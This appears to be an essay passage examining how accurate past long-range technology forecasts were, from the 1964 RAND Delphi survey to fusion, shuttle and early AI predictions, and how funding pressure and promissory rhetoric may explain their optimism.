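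Few of the respondents can have been experts on everything they gave dates for. The science panel considered fusion, gene repair, synthetic food and telepathy, and volunteers from other panels could answer too. One respondent complained that he would rather have a single expert's opinion than the opinions of several experts diluted by "a multitude of incompetent guessers". Gordon and Helmer accepted much of this criticism. They thought that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous. They regretted asking for exact dates for things that develop gradually, and wished they had pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions.

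Another respondent objected that a published forecast can change the outcome. If experts announce that the Soviet Union will reach the Moon first, the United States may try harder and win. The researchers replied that an honest forecast is still possible. Let f(x) be the chance of an event after experts announce that its chance is x. They only have to find a value for which

f(x) = x

Suppose that f(x) = 0.8 − 0.4x, so that a confident announcement makes people complacent. The consistent forecast is then 0.8/1.4, or about 57 per cent. This answers the logical objection, but respondents could still skew their answers to influence policy, as the researchers conceded.

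The fiercest attack on Delphi came from inside RAND, in the psychologist Harold Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975). Sackman judged Delphi by the standards social scientists apply to questionnaires, and argued that it failed on the choice of experts, the wording of questions and the measurement of reliability. He also thought the agreement it produced came largely from group pressure. He acknowledged that he relied on illustrative examples instead of examining every relevant study, and that he didn't systematically compare Delphi with competing methods.

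Two replies to Sackman appeared the same year. Joseph Coates, who worked on technology policy, called Delphi a last resort for complex problems that no adequate model covers, and thought Sackman had missed the point by treating it as science. That may be a good reason for a planner to use Delphi, but it doesn't support the survey's dates. Peter Goldschmidt, a health researcher, argued that Sackman had blamed the method for the faults of badly run surveys. This is a fairer argument, and the 1964 survey had several of those faults. But the history of the IQ item supports Sackman, because the respondents converged on a date further from the truth than their date at the start of the third round.

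Later users often asked narrower questions. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), an edited collection, includes surveys on plastics and the steel industry, where forecasts can be given in tonnes. RAND researchers also tried to test the method's accuracy without waiting decades, by using almanac questions, whose answers are in reference books but aren't known exactly by the respondents. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) examined whether such results also applied to predictions about the near future. Success at either task would be only weak evidence that the method could forecast a machine or a power station 25 years away.

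### Two retellings from RAND

Three years after the survey, Helmer, one of its creators, was more confident than the panels had been. In *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967), a paper for a conference in Tokyo, he called it "virtually certain" that there would be a permanent colony on the Moon by 2000, and thought that people would "almost certainly" have landed on Mars. He considered it "very probable" that fusion power would compete economically with other sources, and that highly intelligent machines would be working alongside scientists and engineers.

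Helmer's confidence about the Moon roughly follows from the survey, since a median of 1984 implies a 90 per cent date of 2000. But the science panel had dated fusion power without requiring it to be competitive. Helmer added that requirement, which made the forecast harder to fulfil, and was still confident about it. He was as confident about AI as about fusion, and more confident about the Moon and Mars, but all four forecasts failed.

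In a RAND article, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) concluded that many of the survey's predictions had come true. Her examples include artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automated translation. She doesn't check whether they arrived on time, so translation counts as a success although it was decades late, and the number of successes can only rise as time passes. The article doesn't mention fusion, the lunar base or the Mars landing.

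Bauman reports one large error in the other direction. The population panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion when she wrote. For 2000 it forecast 5.1 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion, or 120 per cent of the forecast. The forecasts were probably too low partly because death rates fell faster than the panel expected. It forecast 10 to 17 deaths a year per thousand people in 2050, but the rate was already about 9 by 2000.

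The article also makes the oddest forecasts sound like the views of individuals. It says one expert predicted that apes and whales would be bred for menial work and one panellist predicted the control of gravity. But the science panel's median date was 2020 for the working animals and before 2100 for controlling gravity, so at least half of those who answered gave each event an even chance by then.

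## What large samples of old forecasts show

The 1964 survey did badly even for a long-range forecast. Mullins scored 61 of its forecasts and found that 11, or 18 per cent, came true close enough to their predicted dates to count as successes. The success rate for all 16 reports in the study was 35 per cent. NASA's 1976 forecast of space technology reached 41 per cent.

The survey's method might explain this, but its subject doesn't, because technology forecasts as a whole succeeded 37 per cent of the time. Forecasts that extended a measured trend, roughly as Moore's did, succeeded about half the time. But nearly all the expert-opinion forecasts in the study came from this one survey, so we can't tell whether polling experts works badly in general or only did so in 1964.

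Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed about 21 per cent of the time. The statistics don't support this for expert opinion. The test could show only whether each method did clearly worse than guessing. Expert opinion succeeded 17 per cent of the time after a few extreme cases were removed, which is slightly worse than guessing, and the sample was too small to rule out bad luck.

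### Were forecasts really late?

Mullins found that events in long-range forecasts happened earlier than predicted about as often as they happened later, which seems to contradict the idea of a shared optimism.

However, this result covers only events that happened. In the main analysis, 236 forecasts had a date of fulfilment and 187 had none. Mullins had also dropped twelve forecasts as outliers because they came true more than 23 years late. Simon's chess forecast, which came true 30 years late, would have been dropped too. If half of the 236 were late, counting the 187 and the twelve as late would bring the total to 73 per cent of all 435 forecasts. The real share is lower, because some of the 187 couldn't be late in any ordinary sense, such as a forecast that a proportion would stay the same. Still, the study is poor evidence that forecasters had no optimistic bias.

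Nineteen of the expert forecasts came true, on average about six years early. That average excludes another 39 that had no date of fulfilment, so it can make the experts look more pessimistic than they were.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in 2002 by asking eight people with scientific experience in industry and universities to rate each item from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant an absurd prediction. Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

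About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The rule was fairly strict. If six of the eight judges gave an item 2 and the other two gave it 3, it failed with an average of 2.25, although three quarters of the judges thought the forecast had come true. Mullins got 38 per cent using different rules and a different selection of forecasts from the same book.

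The best-rated items included business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The four worst were human hibernation for hours or days, hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list, though that might have meant only that they found each estimate reasonable. Muehlhauser found a clue to their confidence in a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or a probability between 17 and 83 per cent. They must therefore have considered the first hundred items more than 83 per cent likely. They got 45 per cent of them right, so they were extremely overconfident.

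The main list did include some AI-like items, such as computers that would help professionals with translation and medical diagnosis. By 2000 both uses existed, but the translations were unreliable and few doctors relied on a computer's diagnosis, so a strict judge would not count either as widespread. Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on the less likely list, in the same broad band of probability as practical fusion and substantial crewed bases on the Moon or the planets. None of the three had arrived by 2000. The two generalists gave AI 33 years, whereas Simon had given human-level work 20. Their longer estimate fits the planning fallacy, since neither man was building a thinking machine.

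### Military forecasts for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher average score, 0.76, for 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged them, though not every scientist judged every forecast. A forecast earned full marks if any developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. Partly fulfilled forecasts earned part of a mark.

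Kott and Perconti judged the forecasts on capability, so a weapon that one army had tried out counted the same as one that every army had bought. They chose this rule because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment.

These forecasts also had advantages over Simon's and Bhabha's. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge. Some of the remaining forecasts were negative, such as one that laser weapons would not be available on ground vehicles or aircraft. Many others described improvements to existing weapons, such as a precision-guided mortar round. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director. Their conclusion that such forecasts can guide research spending suits a laboratory that has to plan decades ahead. They repeated this conclusion for NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025).

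### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022 Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It searched 475 documents, about a third of their nonfiction. Most of the predictions were about events at least thirty years away. Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein about 35 per cent. Arb's client thought Asimov's correct predictions were the most impressive, because many were detailed and far from obvious.

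The idea was to choose people whose fame didn't depend on having been right. One reader doubted that this worked, since writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may have dropped out of the canon.

Readers also challenged individual verdicts. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The scorers marked this wrong because they took him to mean travel for the general public. A critic pointed out that the first satellite flew only eight years later. The scorers kept their verdict, and the context supports their reading, because Heinlein had just described an elderly aunt living on the Moon. Another prediction was that a single radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. The scorers had marked it correct, citing autopilots and an airborne command post, but agreed to change it to "ambiguous".

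Asimov made a good forecast about AI in 1964, when he wrote that robots would exist in 2014 but would be neither common nor very good. The RAND survey's automation panel was far less cautious that year.

| Forecasts scored | Number | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 reports, 1964 to 2000 | 435 | Within 30% of the forecast period, or within a stated range | 35% |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 100 | Average rating of "good" or better | About 45% |
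| Military forecasts, 1991 to 2000 | 81 | A working system anywhere by 2020 | 76% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Hundreds | Scorers' verdict | About 35 to 50% |

The success rates aren't comparable. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success, but Mullins would count it as a failure, because the weapon came 15 years early and a 25-year forecast may miss by only seven and a half. An earlier study that used Mullins's 30 per cent rule found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. Comparisons within one study are safer, because the same judges apply the same rule throughout.

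### Information technology was easier to forecast

In the two studies that allow such a comparison, forecasts about computing and electronics were more accurate than those about other technologies. Kott and Perconti report that about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. In their own sample, forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap this large would arise in fewer than one in two hundred samples, or about one in thirty under a stricter definition of success.

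Albright's explanation was that steady improvements and falling costs in computing and communications were already visible in 1967. Forecasters could extend these trends, as Moore had done in 1965.

These scores leave out developments that nobody predicted. *Technological predictions*, a look back at forecasts made between 1903 and 1970, points out that people failed to foresee some of the most important developments in information technology, including mobile phones, the internet and software as we know it. The most ambitious communications device in its examples was the television phone. Still, the forecasts that people did make about information technology turned out fairly well. Kott and Perconti concede that their study also leaves out developments that nobody predicted.

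The early AI forecasts don't fit the pattern. AI runs on computers, so if information technologies were simply easier to predict, AI forecasts should have been about as accurate as those for chips. But Moore's chip forecast has a lateness ratio of 1.4, while the famous AI forecasts have a median of at least 3, no better than the fusion forecasts. Albright's explanation accounts for this exception, because AI researchers had no measured trend to extend.

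The military forecasts of the 1990s support this reading. Some, such as those for a robotic scout vehicle and a crewless tank, required a degree of machine intelligence, and most judges accepted these two as largely fulfilled. But each described a machine for one particular job. Command and control, which covers interpreting information and making decisions, scored 0.81, the lowest of the three information categories.

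### Did energy decide which forecasts failed?

In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall offers another explanation for the pattern, arguing that the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s failed roughly in proportion to the energy the predicted technologies needed. Americans' energy use per person had grown by about 2 per cent a year for two centuries, a trend he calls the Henry Adams curve, and forecasters assumed that it would continue. The growth stopped in the 1970s, and money and talent then moved into fields such as computing, where energy mattered less. According to a review in Astral Codex Ten, Hall attributes the halt to the failure to switch to nuclear power.

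Energy use levelled off in the late 1970s at about 10 kilowatts per person. Had it kept growing at 2 per cent a year for another 49 years, it would have reached about 26 kilowatts, 2.6 times as much and enough for a lot of supersonic travel.

Hall's rule fits many of the results for transport and power. Supersonic airliners, Mars expeditions and space colonies all need enormous amounts of energy, and all fell far short of their forecasts. Computers, which needed little energy, exceeded their forecasts.

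AI is a counterexample to Hall's claim. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the computers of the 1960s used no more electricity than a small factory, yet AI was as late as fusion. Modern AI needs far more energy, but the United States of 1970 could easily have supplied enough to train GPT-3. David Patterson and colleagues at Google estimated in 2021 that the training took about 1,300 megawatt-hours, which a large nuclear reactor generates in under an hour and a half. Researchers in 1970 lacked a computer that could do anything so useful with that energy.

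Nuclear submarines are the opposite exception to Hall's pattern, because they used a lot of energy and still succeeded. The Nautilus had engines of about 10 megawatts for a crew of roughly a hundred. That is about 100 kilowatts per person, ten times what the average American uses for everything. It sailed on the date Rickover had set. This is weaker evidence against Hall than AI is, because the Nautilus went to sea two decades before American energy use flattened. But the nuclear bomber also needed a lot of energy, and Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, when American energy use was still rising. Energy therefore explains neither the submarine's success nor the bomber's failure. The bomber failed because, unlike the submarine, it couldn't carry its shielding.

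The flat curve in energy use per person is also partly a result of the failed forecasts. If airlines had bought a thousand supersonic airliners, the aircraft would have burned a great deal of fuel and raised that figure. Hall's favourite machine, the flying car, failed at deployment, and cheap energy alone would not have solved the problem of organising the traffic. By 1933 a company had built an aircraft that could land almost vertically, fold its rotor blades and drive along a street. Hall concedes that mass use would require a new air traffic system, since the United States has about 200,000 aircraft and nearly 300 million cars.

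### What old forecasts can't tell us

Muehlhauser searched for studies like these for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. His most important reason for this comparison is that they lack a baseline for difficulty. Anyone can get a high score by predicting easy things, such as a world population above five billion in ten years. Without knowing how difficult each forecast looked when it was made, we can't tell from scores or lateness ratios whether the people who forecast computers were more skilful than those who forecast rockets, or just had an easier subject.

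Vague wording is a bigger problem in forecasts about AI than in forecasts of Moon landings or generating capacity. Missing probabilities matter less here, because Kahn and Wiener and the 1964 panels indicated how confident they were, and both groups were badly overconfident.

His other objections matter less for the scores. Missing records mainly affect forecasts of things like city populations, since everyone knows whether fusion power stations exist. Forecasters in every field had little reason to be accurate, because hardly anyone planned to check their work. None of the studies was an experiment, though, so they can show that forecasts in one field did better, but not why.

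### Recent AI forecasts that were too low

Recent forecasts are hard to reconcile with a permanent bias towards optimism among AI enthusiasts. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions for 2025 of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on a set of professional cybersecurity problems was 62 per cent, and the result was 82. On simple computer tasks they expected 60 per cent, and the result was 72.6. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion, a delivered share of 190 per cent. OpenAI raised its rating of the risk that AI could help people make biological and similar weapons, which they had given a 30 per cent chance of happening. They were almost exactly right about advanced mathematics and machine-learning research problems,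 and too high on a programming test and on public concern about AI. Forecasting one year ahead from recent data is far easier than forecasting twenty years ahead from almost none, so these results are weak evidence of how they would have done in Simon's place.

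## Funders and the pressure to promise

Many of the least accurate forecasters needed governments to pay for their work. A fusion laboratory, a space agency or an aircraft maker could gain from predicting an early date even if nobody there believed it. Promissory rhetoric means statements about the future that people make to win money, permission or support. If it explains most of the errors, then the errors are little evidence of a shared weakness of judgment.

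### Honest and deliberate errors

In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, distinguishes two causes of overoptimistic plans. Optimism bias is an innocent mistake, whereas in strategic misrepresentation planners deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to get a project approved, which he calls lying. A consultant told him about an engineer who always gave low cost estimates because with the true ones "nothing would be built".

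In 2003 Flyvbjerg and Kahneman argued in Harvard Business Review about whether forecasting errors came from honest optimism or misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg thought the planning fallacy explained errors mainly where political pressure was insignificant. Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo replied that Flyvbjerg had dismissed honest optimism only because overruns had persisted for so long. They said this assumed that experts learn from past mistakes, which Kahneman and Lovallo doubted. By Flyvbjerg's account, he and Kahneman later agreed that both optimism and misrepresentation play a part, and that misrepresentation probably dominates when the stakes and the pressure are high.

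Self-delusion and deception both make projects late and expensive, so we can't tell from the results alone which was at work. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) look at the forecasters' incentives and their chances to learn. Weather forecasters have no reason to lie and get quick feedback, so they show little bias. Small business owners gain nothing by fooling themselves, yet a third consider success certain, and more than 80 per cent of such ventures fail. Computer game companies get plenty of practice but, to take sales from rival games, keep announcing release dates they don't meet.

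Their best evidence compares railways with roads. Railway projects usually compete for a limited national budget, while road agencies typically receive a block grant. Cost overruns are about twice as large for railways. Railway planners also overestimated passenger numbers by around 100 per cent on average, while road planners showed no such bias. In a study of 234 projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were a stated cause of error for a quarter of the railways and none of the roads. If road overruns come from honest optimism, competition for money might account for about half of the railways' overruns. The estimate is rough because planners work on more roads than railways, which gives them more chances to learn.

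The Sydney Opera House, which Buehler and colleagues used to illustrate the planning fallacy, may be a poor example of sincere optimism. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, published a budget of 7 million Australian dollars before an election, and the building cost 102 million. The architect's son, who was defending his father, said that the published budget was an eighth of the real one. If so, politics accounts for a factor of eight and honest error for a factor of about two.

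Early AI and fusion researchers had reasons to impress sponsors and waited decades to learn whether their forecasts were right, so we would expect both exaggeration and honest misjudgment. To distinguish the two, we can compare what researchers told funders with what they told colleagues, and check whether people with nothing to gain gave later dates.

### How promises become obligations

Sociologists have studied promises of this kind without assuming that anybody is lying. In his 1993 doctoral thesis, Harro van Lente examined how expectations shape technology. Researchers claim that something will be possible, and funders and rivals start to plan around the claim. The researchers then have to pursue it because others expect them to. The field is now called the sociology of expectations, after articles such as Borup, Brown and colleagues' *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*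 (2006). In *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), Brown and Michael argue that expectations matter most before a technology has proved useful, when it still needs continued investment.

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied missile guidance, made the testable suggestion that managers and users are often more confident in a technology than the people who build it, because the builders see what goes wrong. The planning fallacy suggests that the builders would be more confident, because they are forecasting their own work.

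### Fusion

The United States began its fusion programme in secret in 1951. Lewis Strauss enlarged it after he became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953, and annual spending rose from about $2 million in 1954 to almost $30 million in 1958. The programme's leaders hoped for a sudden breakthrough like the wartime atomic bomb. But because the work was secret, Strauss could fund it without promising the public a date for fusion power.

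The second Geneva conference, in September 1958, turned fusion research into a public contest. Britain had announced its ZETA results that January, and British newspapers had accused the Americans of delaying the news until they had something of their own to show. Strauss wanted the American exhibit at Geneva to include a machine that produced genuine fusion neutrons. Leading researchers spent much of their time preparing, setting up and dismantling the exhibits. Time's *Monster Conference* reports that the Commission also released a 216-page book on the history of its programme.

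The journalist Charles Seife argues that such grand hopes push fusion researchers into unjustified claims. *Fusion history beyond the fiascos* (2009), a review of his book in Nature, criticizes him for concentrating on controversies involving a few isolated individuals. The best counterexample to Seife's argument is Edward Teller, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, which had its own fusion group. Teller told the Geneva conference that fusion power might not be economical before the end of the century. An earlier date would have helped his laboratory, but he described a wait about twice as long as Cockcroft's twenty years.

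Fusion budgets and optimism rose together in the 1970s, after good experimental results. In 1969 British physicists took their instruments to Moscow and confirmed that a Soviet tokamak was as hot as its builders claimed. American spending began to rise steeply after 1972, and the oil embargo of 1973 increased it further.

Robert Hirsch, who led the American programme during that growth, wanted an early experiment with real fusion fuel, which would impress Congress more than another study of hot hydrogen. Many Princeton physicists would have preferred a more gradual approach. This fits MacKenzie's idea, since the manager was more ambitious than the researchers. The committee that recommended the Princeton reactor in July 1974 consisted of Hirsch, three of his assistants and the fusion directors of the four main laboratories, so every member had an interest in the programme's growth. Even so,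 the reactor's first goals were modest, according to PPPL (2014). It was to produce 1 to 10 megajoules of fusion energy per pulse and give researchers experience with large tokamaks.

Hirsch later turned against the tokamak. In 2002 he told a National Academies committee that the arguments against commercial tokamaks using deuterium and tritium were "strong and compelling", according to *Hirsch Critiques US Fusion Program* (2002). He thought the tokamak's shape and the shielding for its magnets made it too large and expensive to compete with fission. He may still have been sincere in the 1970s, because engineers had learned a great deal about reactor design since then.

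Sponsors sometimes wanted less publicity than researchers did. In 1978 a Princeton tokamak reached a record temperature, and the Department of Energy apparently wanted to keep the result quiet. The energy secretary, James Schlesinger, was furious when newspapers across the country reported it (Herman, *Fusion*, 1990).

Researchers could also please a government without making up a date. *Constructing a Tokamak* (Gingras and Trépanier, 1993) describes how scientists presented a tokamak as a national project and adapted it to the government's priorities.

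### The shuttle's flight rate

In 1970 the White House budget office wanted economic evidence for the space shuttle, and NASA, which wanted the shuttle, hired the consulting firm Mathematica to provide it. Klaus Heiss and Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, directed the work. The title page of their *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (1972), a later report from the same contract, shows that NASA was the client.

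The result depended heavily on how often the shuttle would fly. If developing it costs F, and each flight saves s compared with ordinary rockets, it pays for itself after

N = F / s

flights. The planned design would have cost about $12 billion to develop. If each flight saved $20 million, the shuttle would need 600 flights, or 50 a year for twelve years. The budget office also discounted future savings at 10 per cent a year, so a dollar saved in 1985 was worth only 26 cents in 1971. That made a high flight rate even more important.

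Mathematica's May 1971 report assumed an average of 57 flights a year. It put the cost of the whole space programme at about $44 billion with the shuttle and $55 to 58 billion without it. All the projected saving came from satellites, which would be cheaper because designers could make them heavier and simpler and astronauts could repair them. Everything else would cost more with the shuttle, at about $18 billion compared with $15 billion using ordinary rockets.

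The budget office looked at past launches and pointed out that everything NASA and the Air Force had launched from 1964 to 1969 would have filled only 51 shuttle flights, or 8.5 a year. In 1985, its busiest year, the shuttle flew nine times.

| Source of the figure | Year | Flights a year | Delivered share in the best year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Hunter of Lockheed | 1970 | 95 | 9% |
| Mathematica | 1971 | 57 | 16% |
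| NASA's mission model | 1973 | 48 | 19% |
| Budget office's count of past payloads | 1971 | 8.5 | 106% |

The 1973 figure comes from a model, listed in a GAO review, of 581 flights from 1979 to 1990. The shuttle had flown 38 times by the end of 1990, about 7 per cent of that total.

The budget office was sceptical, but it also added to the pressure. In May 1971 it proposed limiting NASA's budget to $3.2 billion a year, and NASA responded with a plan that kept shuttle spending below $1 billion a year, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision*. Companies competing for the work therefore had to offer a shuttle that was cheap to develop as well as to fly. Grumman reported that carrying the hydrogen in throwaway tanks would cut the cost of development from $7.8 billion to $6.5 billion and the cost of a flight from $4.29 million to $4.22 million. Such precise estimates are hard to believe for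 a vehicle nobody had built. Hunter had made a far bolder claim in 1970, proposing that 95 flights a year would bring the cost down to $350,000 each (*The Space Shuttle Decision*).

The shuttle's own programme manager didn't believe the high flight rates. Robert Thompson, who ran the programme from 1970 to 1981, testified at the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Public Hearing* (2003). He recalled that Mathematica had found that flights got cheaper the more often the shuttle flew, so it had added as many flights as it could. He said that no reasonable person expected 50 flights a year, and that he and his colleagues had never expected more than 10 or 12. He was speaking three decades later and knew how things had turned out. But he also said that the fuel tank factory had room to expand only enough to support 24 flights a year, which is easier to check than his memory of what people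 expected.

This is much better evidence of misrepresentation than anything in the fusion record. The shuttle took only 1.5 times as long as forecast to reach its first flight, which is a normal amount of optimism. But the flight rate Mathematica used to justify the shuttle was more than six times the highest rate it achieved. The two errors aren't strictly comparable, because forecasts of use are often less accurate than forecasts of a first flight.

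### AI researchers and their sponsors

According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), AI also grew largely through public investment, and most federal support came from the Pentagon, especially its research agency, ARPA. In the 1960s ARPA made large grants to a few institutions, such as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Tech. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, a chapter on an educational website, describes these grants as having a broad mandate, so researchers didn't have to promise a particular product.

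But the boldest AI forecasts came before most of this money. Simon and Newell made their ten-year forecasts in 1957, before ARPA was founded in 1958 and opened its computing office in 1962. They were addressing operations researchers, who weren't deciding whether to give them a grant. Simon and Newell did have sponsors, though. Newell worked for RAND, and their first program ran on a RAND computer that the Air Force had paid for.

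Simon seems to have believed what he said. Edward Feigenbaum, then a student, remembered him telling a class in January 1956 that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. Simon had no reason to impress a sponsor there, and he sounded as confident as he did in public.

AI's founders could be more restrained when they asked for money. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to hold the Dartmouth workshop. They optimistically thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one problem in a summer, but they gave no date for a thinking machine. The foundation granted them $7,500.

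Machine translation fits the funding explanation better. Léon Dostert's 1954 demonstration, with its forecast of success in three to five years, helped attract sponsors. The CIA later gave his university more than a million dollars for translation research, channelled through the National Science Foundation.

Hans Moravec told the historian Daniel Crevier that researchers had promised ARPA too much and fallen short. They felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. Patrick Winston also complained about exaggeration in the lean years. But published forecasts of human-level AI seem to have become rarer after 1973, so the promises in grant proposals were probably about more limited systems.

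### The reviews of 1966 to 1973

In 1964 the American agencies that paid for machine translation set up a review committee chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had already doubted Minsky's forecasts and didn't depend on translation grants. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. A few systems were in regular use by then, including one at the Air Force, and many readers were satisfied with a quick, rough translation.

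Hutchins writes in *ALPAC* (1996) that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and made an interest in the subject "almost shameful". In a later history, *Machine Translation*, Hutchins says that most research funding stopped for a decade and that research revived in the 1980s. But the committee also made ambitious claims. It wanted more support for computational linguistics and, as the blog post *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008) recalls, compared the field's challenges to those of particle physics.

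In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but ARPA's managers had begun to expect more practical results.

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants and asked James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, to assess the field. Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that the field's discoveries had not had the impact researchers had promised. He described his report as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. The council then cut its support for most British AI research.

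Lighthill also reported letters from scientists, some of whom thought that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised readers to compare earlier predictions with what had happened. Most of the computer scientists in the 1972 poll were more cautious. The letter writers may have exaggerated because Lighthill was advising a funder, or they may have belonged to the optimistic minority.

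These cuts gave individual researchers little reason to be careful. The translation review came twelve years after Dostert's forecast, and the loss of funding hurt the whole field, including people who had promised nothing. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that this kind of diffuse accountability encourages misrepresentation. Brown describes a similar cycle of hype and disappointment in biotechnology, though he admits he may be exaggerating it.

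### Can funding shape sincere beliefs?

The early dates given for fusion power and intelligent machines in the 1964 RAND survey are hard to explain by salesmanship alone. The respondents were anonymous, so they couldn't win a grant with an early date. However, many of them had ties to RAND, which depended heavily on Air Force money.

Supporters of the funding explanation can reply that people sincerely believe what their field promises. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* points out that science and technology are full of informal expectations as well as formal forecasts. Experts who answer an anonymous questionnaire have already heard their colleagues' promises.

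Funding can also make a field more optimistic without changing anyone's mind. In an invented example, 50 researchers expect success in 20 years and 50 expect it in 60. A sponsor funds 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. The funded field then has 40 optimists and 10 pessimists, so its median forecast is 20 years even if everyone answers a survey honestly.

This reply makes the funding explanation hard to disprove, because the explanation then predicts early dates whether or not forecasters are sincere. The explanation would be more convincing if forecasters who risked their own money were consistently more cautious. IBM was too cautious about its early computers, but AT&T was far too optimistic about the Picturephone, which it paid for itself.

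Funding also cannot fully explain the optimism of early AI forecasts. Turing published his forecast in a philosophy journal in 1950, before there was an AI field to fund. Government money may have helped optimists dominate the field in the 1960s, but some of them were optimistic before it arrived.
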